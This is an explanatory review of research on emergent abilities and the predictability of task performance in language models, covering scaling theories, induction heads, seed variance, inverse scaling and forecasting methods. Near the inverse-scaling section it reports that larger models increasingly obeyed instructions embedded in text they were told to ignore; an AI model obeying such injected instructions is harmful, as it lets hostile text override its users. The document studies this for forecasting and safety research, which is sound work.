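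Lu and colleagues can reply that in-context learning improves gradually. According to Bonial and colleagues, it becomes more powerful with scale until it reaches a critical point at which the model can solve a given task. That may well be right, but it doesn't solve the forecasting problem. A developer who knows that in-context learning will be somewhat stronger in the next model still doesn't know which new tasks that model will be able to solve.

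Other work gives some support to the claim that many abilities depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained mostly on English, and trained one version further on only Basque text and another on Basque text with 20% English mixed in. Both versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text. But the mixed version's accuracy on Basque test questions rose by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version's accuracy never rose sharply.

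Elhady and colleagues then tested in-context learning separately, using puzzles with no natural language, such as picking the largest number in a list after seeing solved examples. The Basque-only model had lost nearly all of this ability within the first 2,000 steps, before the gap in Basque accuracy was visible. The mixed model kept more than 94% of it.

This result fits the view that in-context learning develops first and other abilities depend on it. It isn't conclusive, because the Basque-only training also changed the model's parameters far more and may have damaged several things. The result also shows that in-context learning can disappear without any sign in the loss.

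### Models trained to reason

The models in the 2024 paper were already old when it appeared. According to heise's German technology-news report *Study*, the researchers nonetheless assumed that their findings would apply to any model that hallucinates or needs careful prompting. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said in TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* that relying on a model for complex tasks without help was probably a mistake.

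Reasoning models have made that advice outdated in mathematics. Problems in the AIME contest state what the solver has to find but not the method. Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 scored 83.3% on the 2024 problems, while GPT-4o, an earlier model without the same training in reasoning, scored 13.4%. The largest Gemma 4 model has since scored higher than o1 did, on the 2026 problems.

Developers had trained these models on mathematics with automatic checks of the answers, so high scores alone don't refute Lu and colleagues. Bonial and colleagues argue that success on tasks similar to the training tasks is poor evidence of general reasoning. For example, a model trained on questions about social situations at work might handle situations at home without having learned to reason in general.

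That is a fair warning about how to read a benchmark, but it replaces the original explanation with another, because if reinforcement learning produced the ability, in-context learning alone doesn't explain it.

Two studies described by Berti and colleagues suggest that such training changes how models solve problems. Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and, separately, for exploring, in the simplest case by writing longer responses with explicit steps. The models began to check their work, backtrack after mistakes and try other approaches. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 23% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Without the exploration reward, such behaviour appeared in only one of the combinations of model and subject they tried. Taking the most common of several answers, with the same total number of tokens, scored 11.6 points lower, so the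 gain did not come just from using more computation.

Wang and colleagues (2026) followed eight models through reinforcement learning and found that most first became reliable at routine steps such as arithmetic, then improved mainly by using more varied strategies. The early phase was weak or absent in models that started out stronger, so what a model learned in pretraining still mattered.

None of this settles whether pretraining sets a firm limit. The decisive case would be a task that a base model fails even with good examples and many attempts, but solves after reinforcement learning.

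Bonial and colleagues say their account would be incomplete if a model could apply its knowledge to new problems even after changes to the prompt that rule out help from patterns in the training data. That is hard to establish for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and much of their evidence is old. In one test, models had to spot a social blunder in a short story. The best model, from Google's Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. Although the paper is dated October 2026, this result is weak evidence about the models of that year.

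Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives a different reason to expect a limit. A model that learns only to predict human writing may develop only the kinds of ability that the writers had. Nolfi contrasts this with learning by trial and error, which has no such limit, and gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Reasoning models are also trained by trial and error, through reinforcement learning on checked answers, so Nolfi's argument gives less reason to expect a limit in them. Nolfi adds that a model limited to human kinds of ability could still exceed humans at them, and that the limit would not make models safe.

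### The safety conclusion

The strongest version of the safety claim is in a University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). It describes language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and says people can keep deploying them without safety concerns, though some will misuse them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, called it premature to regulate on the basis of existential threats. Gurevych was more careful, saying the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Bigoulaeva and colleagues repeated in 2025 that such concerns were overstated.

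The experiments can't support the strong version. They give some reason to doubt that the models of the time had formed plans unrelated to their prompts, though benchmark questions with a single right answer are a poor way to look for such plans. They don't show that a model is safe when a user asks for something dangerous. If a model can help break into a computer network when given suitable examples, having to provide them is a small obstacle to an attacker.

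Dependence on the prompt doesn't make abilities predictable either. Chain-of-thought prompting revealed mathematical ability that did not show up when the same models were asked directly. A safety team will not find an ability of this kind until someone tries the right prompt.

The claim that a model only does what its prompt specifies also gets weaker as instructions get broader. A user can tell an AI agent to fix a program and let it choose dozens of steps that no example has demonstrated. The 2024 press release did not exclude agents or models with tools from its claims, but Bonial and colleagues exclude them from their account because feedback and outside computation can substantially change what a model can do.

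## Why might an ability appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly?

Any one task makes up so little of the text that a sudden improvement on it barely affects the average loss. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by only 0.000005.

Changing the metric removes some jumps but not all of them. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found marks where certain scores begin to rise but doesn't explain why they do. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these jumps, and more than one may be true of the same ability.

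### Many small jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that models learn in indivisible pieces, or quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and a model either has it or doesn't. Michaud and colleagues assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the share of tokens that need the kth one is

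p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

In the simplest version, each token needs exactly one quantum, and its loss is higher by a fixed amount until the model has learned that quantum. After the model has learned n of them, its reducible loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over all the quanta it still lacks. That sum is roughly proportional to

∫ k^−(α+1) dk from n to infinity = n^−α / α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N. The sudden steps alone then produce the usual scaling law, with reducible loss proportional to N^−α.

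If α = 1, which is far too high for language models but keeps the numbers simple, 61% of tokens need the most common quantum, while only about one in 16,000 needs the 100th. When a model learns the 100th, its loss on those tokens drops all at once, but its total reducible loss falls by just 1%. A test of that skill would show a jump, while a test that draws on quanta from across the ranking would show steady improvement.

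To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues invented 500 puzzles. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies in the training data followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. As small networks grew or trained on more data, their average loss fell smoothly, but they learned each puzzle suddenly, generally starting with the common ones.

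The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which have up to 6.4 billion parameters by their count, on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They can explain this if most tokens need several quanta, but that makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they did not have repeated runs at each size.

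They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters affected the smallest model's predictions. Many groups made sense, and their sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the agreement is a weak test of the theory.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a model of the data to derive the power-law frequencies that Michaud and colleagues assumed. But it suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than entirely one by one. If so, the loss curve would still be smooth, but the individual steps would be less sudden.

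### Tasks that need several skills at once

A score can also rise steeply because a task combines several skills. To solve a maths word problem, a model has to understand the text, choose a method and calculate correctly. If successes at these steps are independent, the chance of solving the problem is the product of their probabilities. The table uses invented figures.

| Model | Understanding | Choosing a method | Calculating | Whole problem |
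|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| C | 85% | 80% | 15% | 10% |
| D | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% |

Between models A and C, two of the skills improve greatly, but the score rises by only nine points because weak calculation limits it. Once calculation improves, the earlier gains also raise the score. The mathematics is the same as in the exact-match argument, but partial credit may not help here, because the answer could be a single token and a grader can't tell from a wrong number which skill failed.

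Michaud and colleagues mention a framework by Arora and Goyal (2023) in which predicting text requires combining several skills from an underlying set. A related model in *From Approximation to Emergence* has a real threshold. In this model, the regularities a network has learned are points, two points are linked if the network can use them together, and an ability appears when enough of the relevant points are connected. If the links are random, nearly every point belongs to a tiny cluster when the average number of links per point is below one. At an average of 1.1 links, the largest cluster contains about 18% of the points, and at 1.5 it contains about 58%. A small amount of extra learning near the threshold could therefore connect many more points and make an ability appear abruptly.

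MMLU probably requires more than one skill at once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model needs both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format, and they attribute the jumps on MMLU to the format. But multiplying the success rates for each skill is only a rough guide to performance on real tasks, because models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others, and nobody has a full list of the skills that most tasks require.

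### Circuits that form quickly during training

The best-documented abrupt change inside language models involves attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the one before it.

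Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models during training. They measured how much the models benefit from context by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, but the average loss showed only a small bump.

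For small models, there is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that an induction head needed only one layer, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced the benefit of context. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at about the same time, based in some cases on only 15 saved copies. Another simultaneous change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both.

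*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same pattern in a toy setting, where the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the induction heads formed. But Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

Induction heads show that a model can quickly acquire a widely useful mechanism with little visible effect on its average loss. But they can't by themselves explain the jumps reported in 2022, because they appeared at a similar point in training in models of all sizes, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for the large ones. Every GPT-3 model had probably formed them, yet only the largest was good at three-digit addition.

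Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such hidden changes. They split the change in loss by token, then by the direction in which training had moved the model's parameters. They then grouped tokens whose loss had fallen at similar times along the same direction.

The first test used a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. The finer division produced one group that was 97% carries. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as the use of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

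Kangaslahti and colleagues found sharp changes in one component of the loss during training, and they conclude that models go through many breakthroughs. They may be right, but the total loss on the same tokens changed much more smoothly. Their results are evidence that models learn abruptly while performance improves gradually, whereas the puzzle about emergent abilities is that performance itself jumps. The method also requires frequently saved copies of the model and a lot of computation, and they have used it only on small models.

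### Chance differences between training runs

Developers usually train one large model of each size, so a scaling curve may partly reflect luck. For example, a training run might either succeed and score 90 or fail and score 5, with success more likely for larger models.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22 | 5 |
| Medium | 40% | 39 | 5 |
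| Large | 60% | 56 | 90 |

The mean rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90. A developer who trained one model of each size would have a 48% chance of seeing a single jump from 5 to 90, at either the medium or the large size. The developer would also have a 28% chance of seeing the score fall at some point as the models got bigger.

Zhao and colleagues found a pattern like this by training 200 models of each size that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. As model size increased, the most common score jumped, while the mean score and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

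There was also a true minimum size for the longer sums. No model with fewer than three layers could do them, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three. But this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained a single model of each size would probably have put the minimum too high.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, so strict scoring did not produce them.

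Repeating the experiment with large language models would have cost too much, so the researchers took a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on different mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all the models scored around chance or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently with only 10%. At the 10% mixture, the smaller models' loss on the answers also clustered significantly, but their pretraining loss formed a single smooth peak. A developer therefore could not have told from the average loss which kind of run they had.

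This is impressive evidence that luck can matter, but the jump on MMLU was modest. Models in the low cluster had not learned to give a valid answer, and many in the high cluster did no better than guessing. Resetting the last layers is also quite different from training a model from scratch.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues had models trained from scratch turn statements into questions, to see whether they would learn the correct grammatical rule or a simpler one based on word order. Greater size made the results more divided. Three-layer models scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

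It isn't clear how common this is in ordinary pretraining. Barez and colleagues report that van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained with different seeds and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs were very different.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average score can stay flat when gains on some questions cancel declines on others. In this invented example, the first three models have the same average even though their scores on both kinds of question change.

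| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 48% | 12% | 30% |
| 3 | 43% | 17% | 30% |
| 4 | 62% | 32% | 47% |

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) examines 56 public models on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, using a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option. As scale increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. The average score began to rise sharply at about the scale where scores on easy questions began their second rise.

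One of the hard MMLU questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave the correct option a probability of 18% and gave 29% to the option that would have been correct without "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but ignores the negation can do worse than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that the temporary decline on easy questions may occur because medium-sized models overfit, which means they learn accidental details of their training data.

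Part of the pattern could come from how the questions were sorted. A question counted as easy if models below the jump had done well on it, but some of those models may only have been guessing. If many of them tend to choose option A, questions with A as the answer will look easy. Scores on the easy and hard groups would then move apart as that tendency grew stronger and come back together as the models learned the subject. Sorting the questions by human difficulty ratings, or with a separate set of models, would be a fairer test.

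Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation for scores that fall and then rise. In one of their toy tasks, the average score got worse over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse.

### Which explanations would allow a forecast?

| Explanation | Evidence beyond toy models | What a forecaster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Many small jumps | Suggestive, in models of up to 6.4 billion parameters | The frequency of the skill in the training text |
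| Several skills at once | Mostly indirect | A list of the skills and a test for each |
| Fast-forming circuits | Strong timing evidence for induction heads in large models | An internal sign that comes before the ability |
| Chance between runs | Partly reset models of up to 1.5 billion parameters | Many runs at each size |
| Easy and hard questions | Scores from 56 public models | Results for each question from weaker models |

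Michaud and colleagues propose estimating how often a skill would help a model predict its training text. In one version of their theory, a network learns a skill after a fixed number of useful examples. If it needed 10,000 examples and one appeared in every million tokens, it would learn the skill after about 10 billion tokens. But nobody knows how to count the tokens that a skill such as planning a cyberattack would help predict.

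Separate tests of the component skills are more practical. In the word-problem example, they would have shown that calculation was the only serious obstacle left, but not when it would improve. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence on internal signs is retrospective, because researchers identified the mechanism after training and then looked for it in earlier copies of the model.

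If luck is important, the right forecast is a probability, and estimating it takes many runs. With a 20% success rate, five runs would all fail about a third of the time. A developer can afford hundreds of runs of a tiny model but not of a frontier model. Even if the developer knew that 80% of runs would succeed, the model it actually trains would still have a one-in-five chance of failing.

Wu and Lo have come closest to a working forecast. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, then averaged the curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not.

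However, Wu and Lo already knew where the jump was. They had located it by eye, at about 3×10²² FLOP for MMLU, and chose the type of curve for each group of questions to match the shapes they had seen. Curves this flexible can give very inaccurate predictions outside the range of the data. Wu and Lo also tested the forecast on only three sets of questions, all multiple-choice. A convincing test would fix every choice in advance and predict a jump that no model had yet shown.

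## Why is task performance harder to predict than loss?

A task score can be hard to forecast even when no ability appears suddenly. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct text. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which scaling laws for loss don't cover. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) went through the calculation of such scores step by step to find where their link with training compute weakens.

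### From the right answer to the score

Calculating accuracy on a multiple-choice question starts with the log-probability of the right option, which is its loss with the sign reversed. This is converted to a probability, then to a share of the total probability of all the options, and finally to accuracy.

In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer the same four-option question.

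| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Loss on right option | Share of right option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.91 | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 4% | 9%, 1%, 1% | 3.22 | 27% | 0 |
| Large | 10% | 6%, 2%, 2% | 2.30 | 50% | 1 |

The loss falls at every step, but the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option has risen even faster than that of the right one.

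Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often this matters using five families of public models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a better score.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the log-probability to a probability did not change how the models ranked. Dividing that probability by the total for all the options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

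Part of the last drop is unavoidable, because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, accuracy never falls as models get larger, yet the correlation is just 0.58. This doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

### Why averaging and the Brier score don't help

Suppose a model answers a four-option question by picking the option it gives the highest probability, and it gives the right option 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly and scores 1. If one wrong option gets the whole remaining 0.6, the model picks that option and scores 0. A probability above 0.5 for the right option guarantees a correct answer, and a probability below 0.25 guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining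 probability among the wrong options.

Such differences do not necessarily cancel out over a large test. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on each of 99 questions. In one version of the test, each of the three wrong options gets 0.2, so the model answers every question correctly. In another version, a single wrong option gets 0.6 on each question, so the model answers every question incorrectly. If the 0.6 falls on each of the three wrong options equally often, each wrong option's average probability is 0.2 in both versions. A forecaster therefore has to know how the probabilities are distributed on individual questions. Averaging reduces random noise, so a benchmark score is steadier than the result on one question.

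The Brier score doesn't solve the problem because it is also calculated from the shares. In the example with 0.4 on the right option, the score is 0.48 if the rest is spread evenly over the wrong options and 0.72 if it all goes to one of them. Replacing the share with the Brier score had little or no effect on the correlations for ARC Challenge, which the previous step had already weakened. This qualifies the argument that some of the same researchers made in 2023, because a continuous metric can remove a sudden jump and still be hard to predict.

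Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to the right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows. But among cases with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, though they did not show that these trends would extrapolate. They already had results for whole model families and did not try to forecast a larger model's performance from smaller ones. Their analysis covers only multiple-choice tests, so it can't explain why scores on written answers or programs are hard to predict.

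### How many tasks improve predictably?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often task performance improves predictably. They took results on 46 tasks from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues, who had fitted formulas linking task error to loss, and sorted the tasks by the shape of each task's curve.

| Shape | What happens to the score as loss improves |
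|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises with little variation around the trend |
| Inverse | It falls |
| Nonmonotonic | It switches between rising and falling |
| Noisy | It rises but varies greatly around the trend |
| Trendless | It stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The researchers deliberately used these informal definitions so the result would not depend on one formula, but others might sort some tasks differently. A different selection of tasks would also change the share. Still, the other 28 tasks came from well-known benchmarks and are too many to dismiss as rare exceptions.

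The finding raises doubts about a common forecasting method, which predicts accuracy from loss by fitting an S-shaped curve. Hu and colleagues point out that this method assumes average loss contains all the information needed to predict performance on every task.

Average loss also depends on which text it is measured on. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, performance followed the same curve for both groups when plotted against loss on C4. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss, probably because C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it must be good at ordinary text before it can reach the same loss on code. On CoQA, which consists of conversational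 questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

The way researchers run a test can also change the shape of the curve. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a project by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), and three of them behaved differently there. CommonsenseQA went up and down in the first project but improved smoothly in the second. The first project used fewer answer options, and the two also differed in their prompts, the number of solved examples, and whether the model chose from a list or completed a sentence. With so many differences, the comparison can't show which one was responsible. MMLU improved in both projects, but the curves had different shapes and amounts of noise.

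The third task, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second project because the models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one. One of the ten tasks could not be compared because the first project's testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct.

Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from two existing projects, which may share biases they did not notice. The second project's models were also small, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. They leave open the possibility that better methods will make task scores more predictable. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues write that scaling laws for tasks inherit the tuning problems of scaling laws for loss and make them worse. Some of the irregular curves may therefore reflect poorly tuned training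 runs.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that a simple formula describes accuracy well for models of up to 17 billion parameters if the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. But it also reports that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Models trained only on C4 kept improving at general questions, while their scores on code and mathematics fell back towards chance. The two papers' findings are more alike than their titles suggest, since both show that a trend holds only for a particular task, training mixture and range of scale.

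### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Task performance is hardest to forecast when its trend changes direction as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get bigger. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and 11 won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not tailor their tasks to them. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the questions were not simply ambiguous.

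McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- **Memorised text.** One task asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder".
- **Imitation of human mistakes.** If having a pet means that John has a dog, and John has no dog, then John has no pet. Larger models tended to reject this valid argument, as people often do.
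- **An easier task that resembles the real one.** Asked what a beagle is *not*, a model may choose "dog" over "pigeon" because it recognises the breed and misses the negation.
- **Misleading examples.** The prompt shows several bets in which good decisions happen to win and bad ones happen to lose. The model then has to judge a bad bet that won.

Training on text prediction may encourage the first two kinds of error, since human writing contains both familiar quotations and common mistakes. A falling loss would then not be evidence that the model was improving at these tasks.

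The evidence for the second cause is weaker than it looks from the curves. Small models scored close to 100% on the logic task and large ones close to 0%, but the correct answer was always "Yes". A small model that always gave that answer would have scored 100% without understanding any of the arguments. The contest also gave no grand or second prizes, partly because many entries did not adequately show real-world consequences.

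Several of the downward trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores on six tasks followed a U-shape, falling and then rising. Scores on one task improved throughout, and scores on the other four still got worse.

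Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier "distractor task". On the beagle question, small models would answer at random, medium-sized ones would do the distractor task instead, and large enough ones would take the negation into account. This explanation is plausible, but they call it speculative and did not test it.

Models could still do poorly on a task even when their scores rose with scale. On the negated questions, even the best PaLM model was close to chance. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 later did well on the betting task but scored below chance on the altered quotations.

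The prompt also affected the trends. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, performance on the four tasks that had still been getting worse with scale became U-shaped or flat. A trend measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a larger model will do with a different prompt.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In one of the contest's tasks, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Loss on the correct response improved until training compute reached about 10²¹ FLOP, then got worse in every model family. Apparently, the small models were learning to copy the pattern in the examples, while the larger ones had become good enough at following instructions that they obeyed the ones they were supposed to ignore. A developer who had tested only the small models would have expected this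 security weakness to shrink with scale.

Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The model families tested included Llama, with models of up to 405 billion parameters. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. Some problems in any large set will show this pattern by chance, so inverse scaling is probably less common than these figures suggest.

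### Causes outside pretraining

A model's task score depends partly on post-training, which happens after the pretraining loss curve ends. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training raised the score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on a mathematics test and from 49.6% to 70.5% on an instruction-following test. The post-training data included the practice questions published with both tests, which may explain part of the gains.

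A model with lower loss can even perform worse on tasks. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, then fine-tuned every version on the same tasks. Across all 1,225 pairs of versions, the one with the better perplexity performed worse after fine-tuning in 62% to 67% of pairs, depending on the type of task, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

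Differences in how the versions were trained probably explain much of this. Some had learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which can help with later fine-tuning but is not what ordinary perplexity measures. The result is a strong reason not to use perplexity to choose between training methods, but it is much weaker evidence about models that differ only in size, for which Zeng and colleagues accept that perplexity is usually a good guide.

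Tools and extra reasoning can change a score without further training. A model that often makes mistakes in long multiplication may get nearly every answer right if it can run a short program, though its parameters and pretraining loss are unchanged. More reasoning usually helps, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

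Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. A model that would normally get 40% of a test right would score 52% if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its average loss would hardly change, because the leaked questions are a small part of the training text. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect contamination in the INCITE models, whose results differed somewhat from those of the other four families.

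Test answers that leak into the training data could also make the curve of performance against model size steeper. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which models memorised roughly 19% more of their training data with each tenfold increase in size. Leaked answers would then help large models more than small ones, and the difference would look like an ability that improves with scale.

Developers can search for leaked questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that text matching misses paraphrases and that questions can also leak through datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a more thorough check, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Checking trillions of tokens of pretraining text that closely would be much harder.

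Small tests add random error beyond the variation between training runs with different random seeds, and this can make steadily improving performance look nonmonotonic. The inverse scaling contest required at least 300 examples per task and recommended about 1,000. If each model in a series has a true accuracy 3 percentage points higher than the one before, with scores near 50%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 300 questions, the larger model of any neighbouring pair will score lower about 23% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this falls to about 9%.

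## Can finer measurements show progress before the score moves?

While a task score stays at zero, small models may already be improving in some other way. A forecaster who finds a quantity that tracks this improvement, called a proxy measure, can extrapolate it instead of the score. A useful warning has to come before anyone has seen the ability, whereas GPT-3's arithmetic was rescored afterward.

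### Sampling until the model succeeds

The simplest proxy is the score itself, measured with far more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 10,000 attempts on average. In 100 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a method called PassUntil. It samples answers to a question until r of them pass, then estimates the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2, and stopped after 10,000 attempts on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks. An estimate from one success is very rough. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the first success could come after 300 attempts or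 after 30,000, so the method depends on averaging over many questions.

To extrapolate, they assumed that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power law. The pass rate for a model with N parameters is then

pass rate ≈ e^(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are fitted constants. In this invented example, −ln(pass rate) halves with each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
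|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 100 million | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1 billion | 3 | 5% |
| 10 billion | 1.5 | 22% |

The two smallest models would usually score zero on a test with 100 questions and one attempt at each. With enough sampling, a forecaster could measure both models' success rates and predict those of the other two.

Hu and colleagues trained seven models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters on code, and seven more on a mixture of code and other text. In each series, they used the six smaller models to forecast the performance of the largest. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and in Emoji Movie, a model must name the film that a row of emojis describes.

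| Task | Training text | Forecast pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error is the paper's headline result, but the other three errors suggest that it was partly luck. The forecasts also didn't extrapolate far. By the 6ND formula, the largest model used only 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. The method predicted slow progress at low pass rates, which is encouraging, but nobody had yet used it to predict a steep rise.

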